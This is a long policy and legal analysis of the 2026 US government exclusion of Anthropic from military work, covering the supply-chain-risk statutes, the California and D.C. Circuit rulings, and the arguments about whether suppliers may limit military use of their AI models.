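# Excluding Safety-Focused AI Developers from Military Work: The Policy Case For and Against

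## What exclusion means and how the 2026 dispute arose

Governments buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from a small number of private companies, some of which refuse to allow certain military uses of their products. A safety-focused developer is an AI company that publicly commits to limits on how its models are built or used and keeps those limits in its contracts. Exclusion is a government decision that bars a supplier from some or all public contracts. Choosing a competitor for a single purchase does not count as exclusion.

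In 2026 the United States excluded Anthropic, a safety-focused AI developer, from defence work after the company refused to drop two limits from its military terms, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans (the two restricted uses). Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and then produce language, or carry out tasks when connected to other software. Courts have so far split on whether the government acted lawfully. Whether it acted wisely and whether it should treat the next such supplier the same way are separate policy questions, because a lawful exclusion can still be a poor purchasing decision.

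Much of the record is public because Anthropic sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, opens with a long statement of facts that neither side contests, except where the judge notes otherwise. The evidence for events after the spring of 2026 is thinner and consists mostly of officials' remarks and press reports.

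### How the military buys AI models

The US Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It can contract with a developer directly, but models often reach soldiers and analysts inside another firm's product. In that case, a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, builds the developer's model into its own system and delivers that system.

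The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* (2026), which relays the BBC, analysts go through satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and the data then passes to Claude and other language models, which help to identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for commanders. Contractors also use AI models as tools, for instance to help write software that they sell to the government, so a model can affect a military product without being part of it.

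Classified and unclassified work run on separate systems, with different suppliers and security levels. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. It offers commercial models to 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

A developer supplies its model with a usage policy, the contract terms that list what the model may not be used for. Anthropic writes a stricter policy for the public than for the military. By January 2026, the department's platform partners had accepted a version that allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the two restricted uses. The policy binds only as a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic has no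 technical means of enforcing it on military systems and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

Other developers write such terms too. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published principles that it says describe its existing Pentagon contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says those contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions".

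### Five degrees of exclusion

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can respond more or less severely. People arguing publicly about Anthropic often conflate these responses, so it helps to distinguish five degrees of severity.

1. Choosing another supplier. An agency buys a competitor's model, and the losing company can bid again next time. Strictly speaking this is ordinary purchasing, and it serves as the baseline for the rest.
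2. Ending a contract. The agency terminates an agreement that is already running. The supplier loses that income but stays eligible for other public work.
3. Barring the supplier from sensitive systems. The supplier may not provide its products for national security systems, either as a contractor or as a subcontractor. These are the information systems that serve intelligence, the command of forces or weapons. A prime contractor must then take the model out of what it delivers for them, though it may go on using the model elsewhere.
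4. Barring the supplier from all federal agencies. The ban now takes in bodies with no military role, such as those that handle housing finance or veterans' benefits.
5. Forbidding defence contractors any business with the supplier. A company that sells to the military would have to stop buying the model even for its purely civilian work.

The last step, a ban on all dealings, is the largest. The earlier steps cover only what the government buys and what may go into those purchases. The ban also covers trade between private companies that does not involve the government, which is why the California court called it a "secondary boycott".

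### From first use to the break

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, the versions of the model that Anthropic makes for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov differs from the commercial product in its safeguards as well as its contract terms. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt activity that Anthropic considers harmful. The monitoring tool on Claude Gov cannot interrupt activity and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. This difference affected staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, in 2025, when the commercial model they were using refused some of their prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

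The government vetted Anthropic at length during these years, when the company's policy already restricted the two uses. The department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviewed Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department. A further agreement in August made Claude Gov available to all three branches of the federal government.

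The dispute began that autumn, when the parties discussed putting Claude on the new GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's technology chief, Under Secretary Emil Michael, began trading emails and draft contract language on 4 December and were still doing so three months later.

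While they negotiated, the department turned its demand into general policy. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), to the Pentagon's senior leadership, the combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. He issued three memoranda that day, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In a section of the strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every departmental contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. The reseller Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*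 gives the timetable as 180 days, which ran out in early July.

The memorandum applied to every supplier and did not by itself exclude anyone. It set a condition of purchase, so a developer that would not sign could expect the department to buy from someone else, which is the mildest of the five degrees of exclusion.

Both sides also made their case publicly. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he spoke to the *New York Times* about them on 12 February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

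Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he said nothing about the models being insecure or open to tampering. He then said that if Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and every other agency. He warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested.

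### The orders of 27 February and the designations of 3 March

The government announced its heaviest measures first, on social media. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Donald Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post he declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which is the most severe degree of exclusion. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

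Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Over the following days, the Treasury ended its use, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. One company that worked with Anthropic replaced Claude with a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

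Hegseth then signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different statute. One, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), the defence statute on supply chain risk, reached Anthropic in a letter the next day. The other rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), the exclusion power in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, summarised the latter in an April order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

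A supply chain risk designation is narrower in scope than either post. According to the government's court filings, the legal effect of the Section 3252 designation is to exclude Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from procurements that involve national security systems. This exclusion still goes well beyond dropping a vendor. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, remarked that the department had invoked a rarely used statute, Section 4713, rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

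On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks, and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with the defence industry. The memorandum therefore went beyond barring the products from the department's sensitive systems, but it did not forbid contractors' civilian dealings with Anthropic. The company's military contracts were then cancelled, according to Al Jazeera's account in Adevărul.

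Negotiations had continued. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

### The removal of Claude from military systems

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and separately challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. The California court suspended the February orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit left the Section 4713 designation in force during the case and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Neither case required the department to keep using Claude, so the removal went ahead.

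The transition ran past Hegseth's six-month period, which ended in late August. At a conference on 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

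That statement was a reply to questions from the BBC. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's text, reports that several people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran as late as the week before the announcement. They also said that Claude was part of Maven. Their account and Michael's cannot both be right about when Maven changed over. Michael was the official responsible for showing progress, some of the BBC's sources would not give their names, and no published document settles the matter.

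There is more agreement on the outcome. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar knows Maven first-hand, but he was also describing his own firm's work for its customer.

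One Anthropic product, Mythos, was partly separate from the dispute. The company announced the model, which is particularly good at finding flaws in software, in April and offered it to government partners for defensive work. The California court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the government as a whole to handle.

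### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. According to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, it argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The petition was still open two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, the Pentagon can for now keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work, while the California decision against the wider restrictions stands.

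| Degree of exclusion | Government act in 2026 | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | "Any lawful use" memorandum of 9 January; contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI | Neither side disputes the department's freedom to choose |
| Ending a contract | Cancellation of Anthropic's military contracts after the designations | Carried out |
| Barring the supplier from sensitive systems | Two designations of 3 March; removal memorandum of 5 March | Section 4713 designation in force, with a request for rehearing; California court ruled against the Section 3252 designation |
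| Barring the supplier from all federal agencies | President's order of 27 February | California court ruled against it |
| Forbidding defence contractors any business with the supplier | Hegseth's order of 27 February | California court ruled against it |

Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those categories are much broader than the two restricted uses, which were the only limits Anthropic refused to drop, according to the undisputed record. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and not for the things the company refuses to do. His answer leaves open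 the possibility of other uses, which the October announcement did not.

Civilian government access to Anthropic's models, by contrast, has been expanding. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available on Amazon's cloud for US government customers. Public-sector cybersecurity teams can use it there after passing Anthropic's vetting, and approved customers may run work that falls under US arms export rules. Three days later, Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, described new federal restrictions on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as a sign that supply chain powers are becoming a more important tool of government.

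### The two positions

The department says it must be able to use any model it buys for every lawful purpose, and that decisions about military operations belong to the commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints. It argues that a supplier that sets its own limits is claiming what Hegseth called "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The department also says that it cannot trust such a supplier to leave its models intact, and that the supplier is therefore a risk to the systems that depend on them.

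Anthropic accepts that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It maintains that today's models cannot reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, that AI enables surveillance of Americans that existing law does not address, and that the company may decline to sell for either purpose. It offered to help the department move to another vendor and regards everything the government did beyond that as punishment for speaking out.

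## What the exclusion laws allow, and why two courts disagreed

Hegseth's two designations of 3 March rest on separate powers that Congress has given the Pentagon to exclude risky suppliers. Both let a senior official keep a company's products out of government systems, and both list ways someone might tamper with those products. They differ in a few words of the definition and in which court hears the supplier's complaint. These differences explain much of why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, though the judges also interpreted the same events differently.

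### Debarment, the ordinary way to exclude a company

Agencies normally exclude a company through suspension or debarment under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. Debarment makes a company ineligible for new contracts throughout the executive branch, generally for up to three years. An agency needs a cause to debar a company, such as fraud, a criminal conviction or a serious failure to perform a contract. Suspension is a temporary exclusion that an agency uses during an investigation or court case. Agencies may use either one only to protect the government, never as punishment. An official who proposes to debar a company must give it the reasons and hear its answer before deciding.

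Debarment also limits subcontracting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a prime contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless the work is for an off-the-shelf commercial product or the contractor has a compelling reason.

This procedure would have been a poor fit for Anthropic. Apart from the dispute over usage terms, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude, and refusing a contract term is not misconduct, so an official would have struggled to name a cause. The supply chain statutes do not require misconduct, because they deal with what a supplier might do in the future. For the same reason, Congress let officials act faster under them and attached other checks.

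### Section 3252, the defence statute of 2010

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 out of concern that a globalised information technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. To order an exclusion, the Secretary of War must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that national security requires it and that nothing "less intrusive" is reasonably available. He must then notify committees of Congress, telling them which milder measures he considered and why they would not be enough. The department's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

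The statute's definition covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The department's 2012 instructions for the law described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The power covers national security systems and the information technology that goes into them, but not equipment that a contractor happens to buy while carrying out a contract. The Secretary cannot use it to direct other agencies or to stop defence contractors from trading with the supplier in their other business. The statute does not require advance notice to the supplier, and in some circumstances the Secretary may also limit what he discloses. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the statute omits notice because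 most targets would be foreign actors with no constitutional right to a hearing. On her account, the written findings and the report to Congress take the place of the hearing that a supplier would get in a debarment.

### Section 4713, the power in the 2018 Act

The head of any agency can use section 4713, which covers information technology more generally. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the agency head must make the same two written findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures. The determination must also specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take, such as refusing contracts to the supplier or barring subcontracts that would use the supplier for the agency's work.

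Here the supplier does have a right to notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The agency head may postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review it, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once.

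| | Debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency's debarring official | Secretary of War | Head of any agency |
| Required finding | A cause, such as fraud or serious breach of contract | Risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch, and many subcontracts | National security systems of the department | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use for its work |
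| Notice to the supplier | Before the decision | None required by the statute | Before the decision, unless urgency justifies delay |
| Less intrusive measures | No separate finding | Secretary must rule them out and explain this to Congress | Agency head must rule them out |
| Court | Usually a federal district court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

In 2018, Congress changed "an adversary" in the definition to "any person" and the catch-all verb "subvert" to "manipulate", and both changes matter for Anthropic. "Manipulate" does not by itself imply ill will. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has, in a plain sense, manipulated how the model functions. But Congress kept "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list, and lawyers commonly use the earlier words in a list to interpret a catch-all at the end. On that reading, the 2018 statute still concerns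 hostile tampering, and "any person" only means that the saboteur need not be foreign.

### Earlier exclusions of foreign firms

The best-known American exclusions of technology suppliers targeted companies that a foreign government might exploit. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and Congress wrote a ban into the defence authorisation act for 2018. The act for 2019 barred agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Kaspersky and Huawei challenged their exclusions in court and lost.

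In both cases the government feared that the Russian or Chinese government could use the products to spy on or disrupt American networks, with or without the company's consent. It did not object to the supplier's terms of sale. The Huawei ban also forbids agencies to contract with companies that use the equipment in important parts of their own systems, even if that use is unrelated to government work. In scope, this is fairly close to Hegseth's order of 27 February against dealings with Anthropic. But Congress voted for the Huawei ban, whereas the government conceded in the California case that no statute supported Hegseth's order.

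The Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain contracts. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the department should have given Hesai advance notice, because the department had shown no particular need for urgency. It also held that Hesai should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond in writing. The court left Hesai on the list while the department corrected its procedure. Judge Lin relied on the decision nine days later.

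### The California ruling of 27 August

The California court reviewed three actions: the President's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to the department and its contractors, and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Lin found that the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered, so she ruled without a trial.

She began with free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say on public matters. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have.

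The government answered that the case involved a failed negotiation, not speech. It said the department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term silently. Lin held that negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and that Amodei had been arguing about the proper limits on government use of AI, not just one contract. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Under Secretary Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Anthropic had also kept its two restrictions for two years, while holding high security clearances, before anyone in the department called them a danger.

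Courts apply a more lenient test when the government acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its practical interests against the speaker's rights. Lin thought this test did not apply, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies are exercises of sovereign power. She also thought the government would fail the test anyway, since a hypothetical risk of tampering could not justify such broad measures. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

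On due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, Lin reasoned much as the D.C. Circuit had in Hesai's case. The government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for public work, a combination that entitles a company to a hearing. Anthropic had no notice of the factual case against it until it sued. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because Michael's memorandum rested on a belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it has no such access, and the government stopped defending the claim. She also saw no emergency, because the department decides when to install a new version of the model and so had time to ask the company about any worry over future versions.

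Lin read Section 3252 as concerning "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". An openly stated refusal is close to the opposite of sabotage. Many suppliers of defence software could slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government did not claim that Anthropic had any special technical means of doing so. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company because of its public statements and one employee's question about a military operation. Lin wrote that if distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough, the statutory limits on the Secretary would mean nothing.

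The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither his determination nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025, though the department had not amended the rule.

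Lin also found the designation arbitrary, meaning the department had not given a reasoned and genuine explanation for it. Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday evening, but Michael's justification is dated the following Monday. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and described only risks in model updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, citing in support the hopeful email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation.

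The government won some points. Anthropic had argued that the President had no constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim because the company had supported it with little more than passing references, so the ruling leaves open whether a president could tell agencies to drop a product after a fair procedure and without retaliating. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on a separate claim about unauthorised sanctions, because Anthropic had not shown that their actions were final.

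Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's order and to bar the agencies from carrying out any of the three acts. The government had asked her to send the designation back to be corrected and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai. She refused because she had found substantive as well as procedural faults. She also refused to delay the injunction, even for seven days.

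### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

The judges in Washington considered a narrower issue, the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain under Section 4713. They did not have to rule on the President's order to civilian agencies or on the boycott.

Anthropic first asked the judges to suspend the designation while they considered it, and on 8 April they refused. Their reason, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. As quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They also wrote that its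 petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk and what counts as urgent, and they did not say that its case was weak. They put the case on a fast schedule.

At the hearing on 19 May, the two judges who would later form the majority focused more on reliability than on sabotage. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas proposed setting aside the worry about a "kill switch in real time", because the department would still be dealing with an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But all large language models are unpredictable, so that alone could not justify excluding one supplier. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle,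 said the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, relied on facts more specific to Anthropic. It started from the company's own account of how it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of values. A company that can do this can also train the model to refuse other tasks. The court added that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's central reasoning, that Anthropic was "willing and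 able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and the department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

Anthropic argued that the Act requires malice by the supplier, which Hegseth had not found. The court disagreed, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The court considered this enough even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could access Claude once it was running. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the resulting test is whether a supplier's actions could have the effect of denying or limiting a function that the government considers necessary for its operations.

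The court rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It accepted the department's finding that no milder measure was reasonably available. Swingle had defended that finding at the hearing by saying the department had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had replied that a customer who distrusts a product can simply stop buying it. On due process, the court held that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

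Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress passed the 2018 Act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is not such a threat. She therefore read the later statute as also aimed at malicious interference, although it says "any person". MeriTalk quotes her description of the choice the majority's reading would give the next contractor: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did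 fall within the definition, but this contradicts her own words, and a "not" is probably missing from the summary.

### Hostile motive and the reach of the two statutes

Lin's and Katsas's conclusions about the definition could both be right, because the two courts applied different statutes. Section 4713 refers to any person, while Section 3252 refers to an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to a company that the Pentagon had cleared for top secret work and was still negotiating with.

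Their reasoning is harder to reconcile. Lin relied on both the word "adversary" and the nature of the listed acts, which she took to be covert. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" also appear in Section 4713, so a judge persuaded by the second part of her argument would have decided the Washington case as Henderson did.

The majority's reading has a practical case behind it. If the 2018 Act is meant to keep essential systems working, the supplier's motive does not matter, because a commander whose system does not respond is in the same trouble whether a foreign agent corrupted it or a well-meaning supplier trained it to hold back. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who also filed a brief for the government in Washington, makes this objection to Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that she gave too little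 weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The limit of such a reading is hard to find. Most software comes with licence terms and built-in limits, and its maker can usually change how it works in the next version. If the ability to limit a product, together with a disagreement about its use, amounts to a supply chain risk, an agency head could designate many ordinary suppliers. The majority's emphasis on training narrows the rule somewhat, because it requires a supplier to be both willing and able to build a contract term into the product. But every developer of large language models trains its models to refuse some requests, so only willingness separates one developer from another, and the department will mostly infer it from how the developer negotiates.

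I would therefore expect later cases to turn on evidence of willingness.

 On the present record, that evidence is thin and the two courts read it in opposite ways.

### The same facts, read differently

Both courts discussed government users whose requests Claude had refused. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusals as proof that Anthropic's restrictions can stop official work. The California court gave almost no weight to the main incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the refusals came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and there was no sign that the agency suspected bad faith or was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

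Katsas and Lin also disagreed about the overseas operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while speaking to a software vendor. Katsas saw an ongoing dispute about what the contract allowed. Lin noted that the government had not said what the executive's concern was or identified any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before any of the February orders, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

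Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems, whereas Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Both statements can be true if Lin meant a model already in use and Katsas meant the next version. In that case, the dispute is about how much support a court should require before it accepts a prediction. Lin wanted an articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would tamper with a future model. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had the ability and had shown some inclination to insist on its limits.

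On free speech, the two courts considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the department had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the department during the negotiations, which Michael's memorandum names as a reason for distrust. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February is strong evidence for the majority's account, because it suggests that signing would have spared the company. Lin thought signing would not have done so, because the government had told her that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. But lawyers wrote that months later, and the ultimatum is better evidence of what Hegseth intended in February. The ultimatum does not explain why his response went so far beyond the contract, and Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing on that point.

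On due process, the courts differed mainly on timing. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice and a hearing after the exclusion, while Lin required them beforehand. The September ruling is easiest to reconcile with what the same court had said about Hesai five weeks earlier if the exclusion was urgent, but the department had negotiated for three months and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more. Anthropic emphasized that contradiction in its request for a stay.

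### What the rulings leave to policy

Neither court decided whether excluding Anthropic was a good idea. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had adequate support for his decision and had stayed within his powers, and it left him to weigh the risks of a new technology. Under this kind of review, judges can uphold a national security decision that they would not have made themselves. Lin said that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Whether her ruling is correct does not depend on whether Claude is the right model for the military.

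The law comes closest to testing good judgement when it requires the official to rule out less intrusive measures. Lin found no sign that anyone in the department had considered any. The D.C. Circuit accepted the official's finding, which settles its legality under Section 4713, but a comparison of benefits and drawbacks is still missing.

The September ruling also makes the policy question more pressing because, while it stands, officials in a similar dispute will have less reason to fear the courts, and limits on the power will depend more on their own restraint. The National Law Review observes that the ruling may turn a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one that agencies can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Trade associations had warned of this in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026),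 which objects to using national security determinations as a weapon in disputes over commercial terms.

### The rehearing petition and the remaining appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a panel of three had decided. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broad legal question. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's own description of the questions in April, or with a published reading of the 2018 Act that could apply to any supplier of information technology. Federal appeals courts grant such rehearings sparingly, and a case's importance does not guarantee one. If the full court takes the case, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended or cancelled it. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court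 to hear the case.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After the September decision, the National Law Review reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. A victory in California would not help Anthropic with the other designation; as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government "only had to win once". Defence contractors must still find out where Anthropic's models are used in the products they deliver to the department, and be careful about what they certify.

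## The argument that the government, not the supplier, must decide on military use

The department bases its case for exclusion on the claim that, in a democracy, the people who decide how to use force should be people the public can remove from office. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made this case in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026) summarises the argument in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, saying that a company that builds world-changing technology and sells it to the military cannot then claim a right to decide when the country may use it in its own defence. She writes that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure".

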